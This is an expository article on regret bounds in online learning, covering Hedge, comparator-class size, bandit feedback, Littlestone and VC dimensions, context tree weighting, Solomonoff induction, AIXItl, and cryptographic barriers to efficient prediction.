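# Comparator classes and regret guarantees for safe learning agents

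## What is regret, and who is the learner compared with?

In machine learning theory, regret is the difference between what a learner lost over a run of decisions and what the best member of a fixed list of alternatives would have lost on the same run. A regret guarantee is a theorem that caps this difference. It ensures that the learner does nearly as well as the best alternative on the list, but not that it does well in absolute terms, so its value depends heavily on which alternatives are listed. The field has several names. *Low-Regret Learning* (2012), an online reading list, gives "prediction with expert advice", "individual-sequence prediction" and "on-line learning", and objects to the last because a learner can work online without aiming at low regret.

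Classical statistics assumes that data come from a process with fixed properties, and judges a forecasting rule by its expected error under that process. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) drop this assumption and allow the sequence to come from any source, including an opponent who adapts to the forecaster. An error count alone then can't show whether a forecaster did well. Being right half the time is poor when the weather alternates between sun and rain, but about the best anyone can do on coin flips. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi therefore compare the forecaster's performance with that of a set of reference forecasters on the same data.

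### The repeated game

A learner plays a game with an environment, which is everything outside the learner that determines the outcomes, such as the weather, a market, or another player. Each round has three steps.

1. A number of experts each give advice.
2. The learner chooses an action, using the advice and whatever it saw in earlier rounds.
3. The environment reveals the outcome, and the learner and every expert take a loss, a number between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as bad as possible).

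An "expert" need not have any expertise. It can be a black box with private information, as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note, or a line of code that gives the same answer every day.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. The learner follows one, and so do its rivals. A comparator is a policy or predictor that serves as a yardstick for the learner, an expert is a comparator whose advice the learner sees in each round, and the comparator class is the set of comparators that a guarantee names. Regret after T rounds is then

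R_T = (learner's total loss) − (smallest total loss in the comparator class).

Because a total can always grow with time, the usual aim is sublinear regret: R_T grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. (Subtraction is a choice. One can also divide, which leads to the competitive ratio, the largest factor by which the learner's cost can exceed the comparator's.)

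In many problems the learner's action also affects what comes next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, an environment whose current state and the learner's current action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Seldin (2025) gives a medical example in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. A doctor who treats the same patient repeatedly faces a Markov decision process, but a doctor who treats a different patient each day does not, because Monday's prescription has no effect on Tuesday's patient. The game above has no state, and everything that follows about it assumes this.

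### Three experts and four days

Suppose the task is to forecast rain, with a loss of 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. One expert always forecasts rain, another always forecasts dry weather, and a third forecasts the same weather as the day before. It rained the day before day 1. The learner follows "always dry" on day 1, "always rain" on days 2 and 3, and "same as yesterday" on day 4.

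| Day | Weather | Always rain | Always dry | Same as yesterday | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | rain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | dry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | rain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total loss | | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The best expert is "always rain", with a total of 1, so the learner's regret is 3 − 1 = 2.

If we remove "always rain" and "same as yesterday" from the list, the learner's regret is zero, because the learner and the only remaining comparator each made three mistakes. Regret can also be negative, because the comparator must stick with one expert for the whole game while the learner can switch. A learner that switched experts at the right moments would have been correct on all four days, and its regret against the full list would have been −1.

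### Why a predictable learner fails

We start with a case that is easier than real life, in which there are N experts and the learner knows that one of them never errs, but not which one. The learner can drop every expert that errs and follow the majority of the rest. Each mistake by the learner then removes at least half of the remaining experts, so it makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which means at most nine with 1,000 experts.

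If no expert is perfect, dropping experts after a single error can drop the best one. The learner can instead keep a weight for each of the N experts, multiply it by a factor β below 1 whenever that expert errs, and go with the weighted majority. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that with β = 1/2 the learner makes at most about 2.4 times as many mistakes as the best expert, plus 2.4 log₂ N. Moving β towards 1 lowers the factor towards 2 but increases the second term.

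A learner is deterministic if the past fixes its next prediction. No such learner can guarantee fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best expert, as an example that goes back to the information theorist Thomas Cover shows. Suppose one expert always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. An adversary who knows the learner's rule can work out each prediction and make the outcome the opposite. After 10,000 rounds the learner has made 10,000 mistakes. But every outcome was either 0 or 1, so one of the two experts was right at least half the time and made at most 5,000. Over T rounds, the learner's regret is therefore at least T/2, which grows linearly with T.

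*Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls this "Cover's impossibility result" and explains that the learner can avoid it by randomizing. The adversary may know the learner's probabilities, but not the outcome of the draw. If the learner predicts 0 or 1 with equal probability, it is wrong half the time on average, whatever the adversary does. The difficulty comes from having to choose either 0 or 1. A forecaster who can announce a 50% chance of rain, and whose loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, can lose exactly one half each day without randomizing.

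### The Hedge algorithm and its bound

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, introduce their algorithm with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. He stakes a fixed sum on every race and splits it among the friends according to how well each has done so far. He wants to finish the season almost as well off as if he had given all the money to the luckiest friend. The algorithm is Hedge, also known as "exponential weights" or "multiplicative weights".

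1. Give each of the N experts a weight of 1.
2. In each round, divide each weight by the total of all the weights. The results are probabilities. Draw one expert at random with these probabilities and follow it.
3. When the losses of all the experts come in, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is a positive number, the learning rate. Go back to step 2.

The gambler splits his money where the steps above draw a single expert, but the average loss is the same either way.

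With η = ln 2 (about 0.69), each mistake halves an expert's weight, so the weather game is easy to work through by hand. On day 1 all three weights are 1 and only "always dry" is wrong, so Hedge errs with probability 1/3. The weights become 1, 1/2 and 1. On day 2 the same expert errs again, and Hedge's probability of error is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. The weights become 1, 1/4 and 1. Day 3 is dry, so both experts with weight 1 are wrong, and the probability of error is 2/2.25, or about 0.89. The weights become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. On day 4 only "always rain" is right, and the probability of error is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. Hedge therefore makes 2.02 mistakes in expectation, and the best expert makes 1, so the expected regret is 1.02.

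The general bound comes from tracking the total weight W, which starts at N. Write L_best for the total loss of the best expert and L_Hedge for the expected total loss of Hedge. At the end of the game W is at least as large as the weight of the best expert alone, which is e^(−η L_best). Taking logarithms,

ln(W/N) ≥ −η L_best − ln N.

For a ceiling on the same quantity, look at a single round. The new total weight divided by the old one is the average of e^(−η × loss) over the experts, with Hedge's own probabilities as the weights in the average. Here the proof uses a classical inequality, Hoeffding's lemma: if a random quantity X lies between 0 and 1, the logarithm of the average of e^(−ηX) is at most −η times the average of X, plus η²/8. The average of X in this case is just Hedge's expected loss in that round. Adding up over T rounds,

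ln(W/N) ≤ −η L_Hedge + η²T/8.

Put the two inequalities together, divide by η, and the total weight drops out:

L_Hedge − L_best ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large, because Hedge is slow to move its weight to the good experts. A large η makes the second term large, because Hedge overreacts to single rounds. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), and it gives

expected R_T ≤ √((T ln N)/2).

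With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 186, or 0.019 per round. The learning rate is 0.074, so even a round with the maximum loss reduces an expert's weight by only 7%.

The figure of 186 bounds the expected regret over Hedge's random draws, and the regret in a single run can be higher. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that with probability at least 99% it exceeds the bound by no more than √((T/2) ln 100), which is another 152 in the example. The best η also depends on T, the number of rounds. If the learner doesn't know T in advance, it can shrink η as the rounds go by, but the bound roughly doubles. Hedge also needs to see the losses of all the experts, including the ones it did not follow. A doctor who sees only how the chosen treatment worked has bandit feedback, and needs a different algorithm with a weaker bound.

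No algorithm can improve on the square-root rate in general. Seldin gives the standard argument, in which every expert's loss in every round is the flip of a fair coin. Any learner's expected total loss is then T/2. But the comparator is the expert with the lowest total loss, chosen after the fact from all N, and for large N and T its total is about √((T ln N)/2) lower than T/2. This gap matches Hedge's upper bound, including the constant, and Seldin describes such a match as extremely rare. No expert in this example has any skill and the learner does nothing wrong, so regret can come entirely from choosing the comparator in hindsight.

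### Origins

The idea is older than machine learning. In the 1950s the statistician James Hannan devised a randomized strategy for repeated games that makes average regret vanish. His bound on total regret grows in proportion to the number of actions, while Hedge's grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. David Blackwell's approachability theorem, which extends von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games to payoffs with several components, yields another strategy with vanishing average regret. Cover later calculated the exact value of the smallest regret a forecaster can guarantee against his two constant experts when it may announce a probability. This is about √(T/2π), or 40 over 10,000 rounds, compared with Hedge's bound of 59 for two experts.

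Computer scientists took up the problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit the modern form of the expert-advice model to Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth (the weighted majority algorithm) and Vladimir Vovk (the aggregating algorithm). Freund and Schapire extended the weighted majority method to any bounded loss. Their bound was √(2L ln N) + ln N, where L is a ceiling on the best expert's total loss that the learner knows beforehand. Without that knowledge, L is T, and the bound in the example above is 379, twice the figure from the later bound. If the learner knows that the best expert will lose no more than 100, the bound drops to 44.

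*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls the low regret of exponential weights "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning". *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026), which studies how to set prices between buyers and sellers, still uses Hedge as a building block and proves Hedge's bound again in an appendix.

### What the bound takes for granted

The proof above uses only that the losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the adversary cannot foresee the random draw. It does not assume that the data follow a distribution or a trend, or that the world is stable. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, in *How to Use Expert Advice*, also make no assumption about how the sequence of outcomes arises, and Freund and Schapire let the adversary see Hedge's current probabilities before setting the losses.

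The proof also holds when the environment reacts to the learner's past choices, but the bound compares Hedge with each expert only on the events that actually occurred. This comparison is called external regret. If the learner had followed one expert throughout, different events might have occurred, and a separate notion, policy regret, accounts for them.

The derivation holds for any value of L_best, so it doesn't require the experts to be good. If the best of 1,000 experts loses 9,000 units in 10,000 rounds, Hedge's expected loss can be as high as 9,186 units without violating the guarantee.

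## How much does a larger comparator class cost in data?

If every expert on the list is bad, the obvious remedy is a longer list. Hedge's regret bound over T rounds, √((T ln N)/2), grows slowly as the list gets longer, because it depends on the number of experts N only through a logarithm. Take the 1,000 experts of whom the best loses 9,000 units in 10,000 rounds. If we replace them with 2^100 experts (about 10^30), one of whom loses only 1,000 units, the regret bound rises from 186 to 589, but the upper bound on Hedge's expected loss falls from 9,186 to 1,589.

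One way to get that many experts is to treat every 100-bit program as a rule for making predictions. Dividing the regret bound by T and setting the result to 0.01 shows that average regret is at most 1% once T reaches 5,000 × ln N. For 100-bit programs, ln N is 69.3, so this takes about 350,000 rounds, or four days at one prediction per second. For million-bit programs (125 kilobytes), it takes about 3.5 billion rounds, or 110 years at the same rate. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of comparators but adds only about 3,500 rounds. These figures exclude the computing time for 10^30 programs, which is a separate and much worse problem.

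### Scoring a strategy without trying it

The logarithmic bound depends on the learner seeing, in every round, how each expert would have done. In Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses this condition to separate prediction from problems where the learner can't judge a strategy without using it. In prediction, the next data point shows how well every predictor did, including those the learner ignored, and regret is logarithmic in the size of the class. In the other problems, the learner may have to try every strategy, and regret is typically linear in the size of the class.

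In a simple example of the linear case, one of N slot machines always wins and the others always lose. A player who sees only the result of the machine just played will lose about N/2 rounds on average before finding the winning one. A player who could see all N results would know which machine wins after one round.

In less extreme cases the learner can adapt Hedge to bandit feedback by estimating the losses it did not see. When it follows an expert that it had chosen with probability p, it divides the observed loss by p, and it records a zero for everyone else. The estimates are correct on average, but they are noisy: with p = 1/1000, the learner multiplies the loss by a thousand in the rare round when it sees it. In the proof of Hedge's bound, this noise puts a factor of N into the second term. The bound becomes (ln N)/η + ηNT/2, and the best η gives √(2TN ln N). No algorithm can improve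 on this by more than the logarithmic factor and a constant. The rounds that these bounds require for an average regret of 1% are:

| Comparators | Learner sees every loss | Learner sees only its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 experts | 35,000 | 140 million |
| All 100-bit programs | 350,000 | about 10^36 |
| All million-bit programs | 3.5 billion | about 10^301,040 |

Many problems lie between the two columns. A doctor with ten treatments and 2^100 candidate rules for prescribing them doesn't need to test each rule, because one prescription gives evidence about every rule that would have prescribed the same thing. The number of treatments then replaces the N outside the logarithm, and about 14 million patients are enough. This works only if each patient is a new case, unaffected by earlier prescriptions. When actions have lasting effects, the learner may have to follow a strategy for many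 consecutive steps to find out how good it is.

### Unequal trust and infinite classes

With infinitely many comparators, ln N is infinite, but the learner can still get a finite bound by giving the comparators unequal prior weights w_i that sum to at most 1.

The result is cleanest under logarithmic loss. Here a predictor announces a probability for each possible outcome and loses −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 90% costs 0.11 if it comes true, and a forecast of 10% costs 2.3. Logarithms turn products into sums, so a predictor's total loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. Write ν_i(x) for the probability that comparator i gives to the sequence x, and let the learner predict with the mixture

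ξ(x) = w_1 ν_1(x) + w_2 ν_2(x) + …

Round by round this is Hedge with η = 1, started from the prior weights. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, derive its regret in one line. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ w_i ν_i(x) for every i. Taking −ln of both sides,

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of comparator i + ln(1/w_i).

The bound holds for every sequence and does not depend on T. With weights w_i = 1/(i(i+1)), which sum to 1, the total regret against the millionth comparator is at most 27.6. With equal weights on all 100-bit programs, it is at most 69.3, whereas Hedge's bound for losses between 0 and 1 is about 3,500 after 350,000 rounds. Prior weights also help with those bounded losses, where ln(1/w_i) replaces ln N in (ln N)/η + ηT/8, but the bound still grows with √T.

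The proof doesn't specify how to choose the weights, and data can't determine them either. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of an unknown function from the integers 0–18 to the same set, with f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they split evenly over the 19 possible values of f(0). A learner that guesses f(0) = 0 does so because it gave simple functions more weight from the start.

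### When the number of comparators is the wrong measure

Some infinite classes can be learned from little data and others cannot be learned at all, even though their comparators look equally simple. In the standard setting, the learner sees a point in each round and predicts its label, 0 or 1. The comparators are functions that assign a label to every point. We assume for now that the problem is realizable, meaning that one comparator is always right.

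The Littlestone dimension of a comparator class is defined using a tree of points, where each point has one branch for the label 0 and another for the label 1. An adversary asks the learner to label the point at the top, declares the prediction wrong, and follows the branch for the other label to the next point. It can force d mistakes this way if every path of d labels agrees with some comparator. The Littlestone dimension is the largest d for which such a tree exists. Nick Littlestone proved in the 1980s that it equals the smallest number of mistakes a deterministic learner can guarantee when some comparator is always correct.

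A threshold comparator labels every point up to some cutoff 1 and every point beyond it 0. For n possible cutoffs on n points, Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, give the dimension as log₂ n rounded down, which means nine mistakes for 1,000 points and 19 for a million. Binary search is optimal. They also computed the exact value for intervals, which have two endpoints, for the first time. It is 18 for 1,000 points.

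If the points can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the dimension of thresholds is infinite. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) builds the tree from midpoints. The adversary asks about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and keeps asking about the midpoint of the interval where the cutoff could still lie. There is always such a midpoint, so the learner can be wrong in every round while some cutoff is right throughout. Randomizing doesn't help much. If the adversary picks the labels by coin flips, the learner still errs half the time, and its regret grows linearly.

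Prior weights don't help the learner here. It could spread its prior over all cutoffs with finitely many binary digits, and it would then make at most log₂(1/w) mistakes against a cutoff of weight w. But after T rounds of halving, the adversary has 2^T stretches to choose from, and the cutoffs in at least one of them have a total weight of 2^(−T) or less. For those cutoffs the bound is at least T, which any learner meets because it can't make more than T mistakes in T rounds.

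By contrast, the class of all functions that assign the label 1 to at most k points is also infinite, but its Littlestone dimension is k. The learner predicts 0 except at points where it has already seen a 1, so it makes at most k mistakes. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) gives this example but calls classes of finite Littlestone dimension "somewhat contrived", since even thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension.

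When no comparator is perfect, the best possible regret also depends on the Littlestone dimension d. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) proves that this regret is of order √(dT), and that sublinear regret is possible exactly when d is finite.

### Smoothed inputs

By round 10,000 of the attack on thresholds, the adversary must choose a point with 10,000 binary digits, and hardly any real source of data could be that precise. *Online Learning* (2011) therefore proposed a smoothed model, in which random noise is added to the adversary's choices, and used thresholds as its motivating example.

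In the usual version, the adversary picks a probability distribution in each round, and the next point is drawn from it. The distribution's density can be at most 1/σ times that of a fixed base distribution at every point. At σ = 1 the points are independent draws from the base, and as σ approaches 0 the adversary regains full freedom. If the base is uniform between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.01, the adversary can confine the next point to an interval of length 0.01, but no shorter. After seven halvings, the interval that still contains the cutoff is shorter than this, so the adversary can no longer guarantee that the next point lands in it.

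The regret now depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the comparators can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no cutoff labels the left of two points 0 and the right one 1. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) bounds the regret by roughly √(T d ln(1/σ)), where d is now the VC dimension, and shows that little improvement is possible. The bound holds even if the adversary reacts to everything the learner has done. The proof shows that the adversary's T points almost certainly lie among a larger set of about T/σ independent uniform draws (up to logarithmic factors), so the tools for independent data apply again.

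This bound assumes that the learner knows the base distribution, but it often won't. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, give an efficient algorithm that needs neither the base nor σ and has regret of about d√(T/σ). This dependence on σ is the best possible without that knowledge, but it is much worse than in the earlier bound. At σ = 0.01, the factor √(1/σ) is 10, compared with about 2 for √(ln(1/σ)). Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, find that not knowing the base also increases regret under logarithmic loss, and that the learner cannot in general avoid this increase.

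### Finite-state predictors

Universal prediction studies how rich a comparator class can become when the task is to predict the next bit of an arbitrary sequence. The simplest class has two comparators, "always 0" and "always 1". *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) gives a predictor that does almost as well as the better of the two. It predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, but randomizes when the counts are close. If it flipped a coin only at exact ties, it would err 75% of the time on 010101…, where either constant errs half the time. Randomizing near ties as well keeps the excess error rate over n bits to about 1/√n, or 1% after 10,000 bits.

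A finite-state predictor has a fixed number of internal states, S. Each incoming bit moves it to a new state, and each state has its own prediction. If the learner knows the rule for moving between states, it can run one copy of the counting predictor per state, with an excess error rate of about √(S/n). With 100 states, reducing the excess to 1% takes a million bits. Hedge could reach 1% in 350,000 bits, since there are 2^100 ways to assign predictions to 100 states, but it would have to track all of those assignments, while the counting method needs only 100 pairs of counters.

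If the learner doesn't know the rule for moving between the 100 states, there are 100^200 possible rules, and Hedge's bound rises to only about 5 million bits. To avoid running a machine for each rule, Feder and colleagues use the last k bits as the state. They prove that the best predictor of this kind has an error rate at most √(ln S / (2(k+1))) above that of the best S-state machine. This gap shrinks to zero slowly as k grows. For 100 states, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 1% only when k is about 23,000 or more.

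Their practical scheme lets k grow with the data, using the method of Lempel–Ziv compression. It cuts the sequence into phrases, each the shortest string that hasn't yet occurred as a phrase, so 00101010100 becomes 0, 01, 010, 1, 0100. The phrases so far determine how much of the recent past the predictor uses. In the limit, the scheme does as well as any finite-state predictor, however many states that predictor has. But the proven bound on the gap between them shrinks only at order 1/√(log n). Ignoring constants, this is still about 18% after a billion bits, so the guarantee is weak for any sequence of realistic length.

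### Context tree weighting

*The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) gives much better results under logarithmic loss. Each comparator predicts from a variable number of recent bits, for instance only the last bit if it was 1, but the last three if it was 0. A tree describes which contexts the comparator distinguishes, and each context has its own fixed probability for the next bit. There are 458,330 such trees with at most five bits of memory, and each further bit roughly squares the number.

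The algorithm computes the mixture over all the trees without listing them. At every node of the largest tree, it gives half the weight to a forecast from the counts at that node and half to the forecasts from the two longer contexts below. A new bit affects only the nodes that match the most recent bits. With a memory of five bits, that is six nodes, so total computing time grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

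A tree with S contexts has a prior weight of at least 2^(−(2S−1)), so by the mixture bound, learning the tree's shape adds at most 2S − 1 bits of regret. (One bit is 0.69 of the units used above.) Learning the probabilities from T symbols adds about ½ log₂(T/S) + 1 bits per context. For 100 contexts and a million symbols, the total is about 960 bits, or less than a thousandth of a bit per symbol.

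Ziv and Merhav (2005), in *On Context-Tree Prediction of Individual Sequences*, return to counting errors and let the number of contexts a comparator uses grow with the length of the sequence. A learner can match the best comparator if the number of contexts grows more slowly than the sequence, but not if it grows in proportion. With one context for every ten symbols, every learner has an expected error rate of at least 5% on some sequence that a comparator predicts without error. A comparator that large can in effect memorize the sequence, and the learner can't know in advance which comparator that will be.

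### All computable predictors

The largest comparator class here contains all computable predictors. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is the mixture of them. It gives a predictor whose shortest program is K bits long a weight of about 2^(−K), the chance of typing that program by flipping coins. By the mixture bound, the regret against that predictor is at most about K bits on a sequence of any length. The total regret against a million-bit program is therefore at most about a million bits, but the bound doesn't restrict the rounds in which the learner incurs it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives another bound for data that follow a 100-bit program exactly, which is that the probabilities the mixture assigns to the wrong next bit sum to at most 69.3 over the whole infinite sequence.

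Program length depends on the programming language, and switching languages can add a large constant. Ebtekar and colleagues deal with this by giving the programs access to all the information the learner already has, such as a snapshot of the internet. They then prove a sharper bound, in which the regret against a predictor is at most the information about the data that its code contains and the learner lacks. An enormous random seed in the predictor's code adds almost nothing to this bound, because the seed is unrelated to the data.

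No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, since that would require knowing which programs ever produce output. No computable predictor can replace it either. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that for every computable predictor there is another, computable in about the same time, that confidently makes the opposite predictions. The first predictor can have infinite regret on sequences that the second predicts well.

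A real learner can at best approximate the mixture, and even a small approximation error can greatly weaken the guarantee. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected log loss, on data drawn from the mixture itself, is within η bits of the optimum. In an environment with prior weight w, the exact mixture has a total squared error of order log(1/w), but the approximation can add an error of order η/w. This is because a predictor can be useless after some rare opening of the sequence while barely raising its average loss, and in one particular environment that opening is certain to occur. With w = 2^(−100) and η equal to a billionth of a bit, the extra error can be of order 10^21. Averaged over environments according to their prior weights, the extra error is only of order η. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can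 do well on benchmarks overall and still fail badly in rare situations.

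## Can a learner match every policy that fits within a time and memory limit?

If we limit the comparators to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per round, there are about 2^l of them, and a large enough computer can run them all. For prediction under logarithmic loss, the learner can run each program for t steps per round, count any that hasn't answered as predicting 50%, and mix the forecasts. This takes about 2^l × t steps per round and keeps the learner's regret against the best program to at most about l bits. So a learner can match every bounded predictor if it has vastly more computing power than they do.

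An agent that acts can't use the actual record to score a program that would have acted differently, because that program would also have seen different events. Marcus Hutter's AIXItl evaluates programs by mathematical proof instead.

### AIXItl

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts from an ideal agent called AIXI, which at each step takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all computable environments with weights like those of Solomonoff induction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that finite computation can't even approximate AIXI. One reason is that two actions can have exactly the same value, and better estimates never settle the tie. If the agent may take any action whose value is within a fixed distance ε of the best, some procedure eventually arrives at one, though there may be no way to tell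 when it has.

AIXItl chooses among programs. Each program reads the history so far and outputs an action and a claimed reward, which is its estimate of the future reward if it stays in control. A program could be selected by outputting an enormous claim, so Hutter admits only programs with a proof that the claim never exceeds the true value on any history. The true value is the expected future reward under AIXI's weighting of environments.

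1. Before the first cycle, write out every string of l_P bits and check whether it is a valid proof, in a fixed formal logic, that some program never overclaims. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for t steps on the actual history. If a program doesn't finish, set its claim to zero.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, observe the result, and go back to step 3.

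Hutter proved that on every history, AIXItl's claimed value is at least as high as that of any program that satisfies the three limits l, t and l_P. Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, that is about 10^36 steps, or 40 billion years per action on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second. The one-time search for proofs takes on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, which is usually far more, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. Even with proofs of 1,000 bits, the search would have to check about 10^301 strings.

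Many good policies fall outside the theorem. Some programs never overestimate their reward, but either no proof of this exists or every proof is longer than l_P. Others choose excellent actions but would need far too long to calculate what those actions are worth. Such a program has to output a low estimate, so AIXItl selects a mediocre program with a higher valid estimate instead. A neural network trained to play a game well would probably have this problem, since nobody knows how to derive from its weights a provable lower bound on its reward across all computable environments. Hutter concludes that if some program of length l and time t outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will do so too, apart from a very large constant factor in time. This follows only if the program also outputs high estimates and provably never overestimates its reward.

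AIXItl can also lose reward by switching between programs. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game, where even a strong player may not know how to continue the plan. A program's claims also need not be consistent from one cycle to the next. Suppose a program correctly claims 5 units of future reward, takes control, and claims 0 in the next cycle, which is allowed because 0 is never too high. AIXItl then switches to another program that claims 1, and the 5 units may never arrive. The theorem still holds because it ranks programs by their claims, but it is not a regret guarantee because it doesn't bound the gap between AIXItl's reward and a comparator's.

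*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes agents with no limit on program length and replaces the fixed time limit with the weaker condition that every computation must end. This lets the agent model a wider range of environments, but it doesn't address how much computation the search requires.

### Why the learner needs more than its comparators

Even a cleverer algorithm needs more resources than the comparators have. For any deterministic predictor, a program that is only slightly longer and slower can output the opposite of every bit it predicts.

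Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that a predictor must be at least about n bits long to eventually predict correctly every sequence that programs of up to n bits can generate. With unlimited computing time, about n + 2 log₂ n bits are enough. Randomizing only reduces the errors from every round to about half the rounds.

The same argument works for any measure of complexity under which flipping one bit adds little, including measures that count time. Suppose we define a program's complexity as its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its computing steps per round. To succeed against all programs of complexity at most n, a learner must itself have complexity of about n or more. A short learner therefore needs roughly 2^n steps per round, about as many as it takes to run all the programs by brute force.

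This leaves open whether a long program could be fast, for example with a thousand times the length and running time of its comparators, but cryptography gives strong reason to doubt it.

### The hidden seed

A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. (A test is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the length of the seed.) Suppose the environment picks a 256-bit seed and shows the learner the generator's output one bit at a time. A program with the seed built in can predict every bit by running the generator. This program is fast, and it is short because it consists of only the generator's code and 256 more bits.

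Suppose an efficient learner without the seed could predict 51% of the bits correctly. We could use it to test whether a stream is random. On 100,000 real coin flips it would average 50,000 correct predictions, with a standard deviation of 158. On the generator's output it would average 51,000, more than six standard deviations higher. This would be an efficient test for telling the generator's output from random bits, and by the definition of the generator, no such test exists. Every efficient learner must therefore be wrong about half the time, and its regret against the program with the seed is about T/2 after T rounds.

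Low regret against this class takes little data but an infeasible amount of computing time. A learner that predicts each bit by majority vote among the seeds still consistent with the stream makes at most 256 mistakes, and after a few hundred bits usually only one seed fits. But finding that seed by trial takes up to 2^256 runs of the generator, or about 10^77.

The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) traces the argument to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work and gives it for functions. Each seed defines a function that labels every point 0 or 1. An efficient learner can't predict the labels of new points, even if it can choose which points to ask about and only has to do well on random ones. So no efficient algorithm can learn the class of all polynomial-size circuits, even though a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn it.

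All this assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, although much of modern cryptography depends on them. The survey explains that some unproved assumption is unavoidable, because an efficient learner for all small circuits would exist if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

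According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), an efficient method for extrapolating arbitrary data would imply that one-way functions don't exist. Conversely, if one-way functions don't exist (in a slightly stronger sense), then extrapolation is feasible for data that fast programs explain almost as well as slow ones. Quantum computers probably don't help. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) proves a similar barrier for quantum learners that predict quantum states, assuming one-way puzzles exist. These are a quantum counterpart of one-way functions, and their solutions may be hard to check.

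People hide seeds even if nature doesn't, and encrypted messages are everywhere. Hutter discusses messages encrypted with RSA, which anyone can read if they can factor a large public number. AIXI would need very little data to learn to decrypt them, because a short (and extremely slow) program does the factoring. AIXItl could do it too in theory, but no practical set-up time would be long enough. The survey also reports that, under standard assumptions about how hard factoring is, no efficient algorithm can learn even programs as simple as finite automata of moderate size from examples.

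I think the objection is stronger in another form, which concerns the comparator.

The program with the seed is in the class only because it is short, and nobody but the person who chose the seed could have written it. A designer who fails to match it has made no avoidable mistake. No efficient design could therefore keep a literal promise to do as well as every bounded policy. This argument does not apply to environments that contain no such secrets.

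### Easy in hindsight, hard in advance

Finding the seed is infeasible even after the fact. In other classes, the best comparator is easy to find from a random sample, but the learner still can't match it online. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) restates an example that Blum published in 1994. In this example, a seed generates a long numbered list of strings, each with a pseudorandom label of 0 or 1. Any string on the list is enough to compute all the later strings and their labels, but not the earlier ones.

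If the examples are a random sample, the learner takes the earliest string with label 1 that it has seen and computes everything after it. It errs only on strings that come before that one, which are rare in the data. But an adversary can present the list backwards, so that each new string comes before everything the learner has seen. If one-way functions exist, an efficient learner can't predict the new string's label much better than by guessing, so no efficient online learner for this class can keep its mistakes to a polynomial number.

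Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, measure this gap for N arbitrary experts. They give the learner a black-box oracle that finds, in a single step, the expert with the lowest loss on any weighted set of past rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner needs total computing time of √N/ε² with the oracle, and N/ε² without it, to bring its average regret down to ε. They also prove that even with the oracle, no algorithm can guarantee an average regret below 1/2 in less than about √N steps. If the data were independent draws from a fixed distribution, time of order log N would be enough with the oracle.

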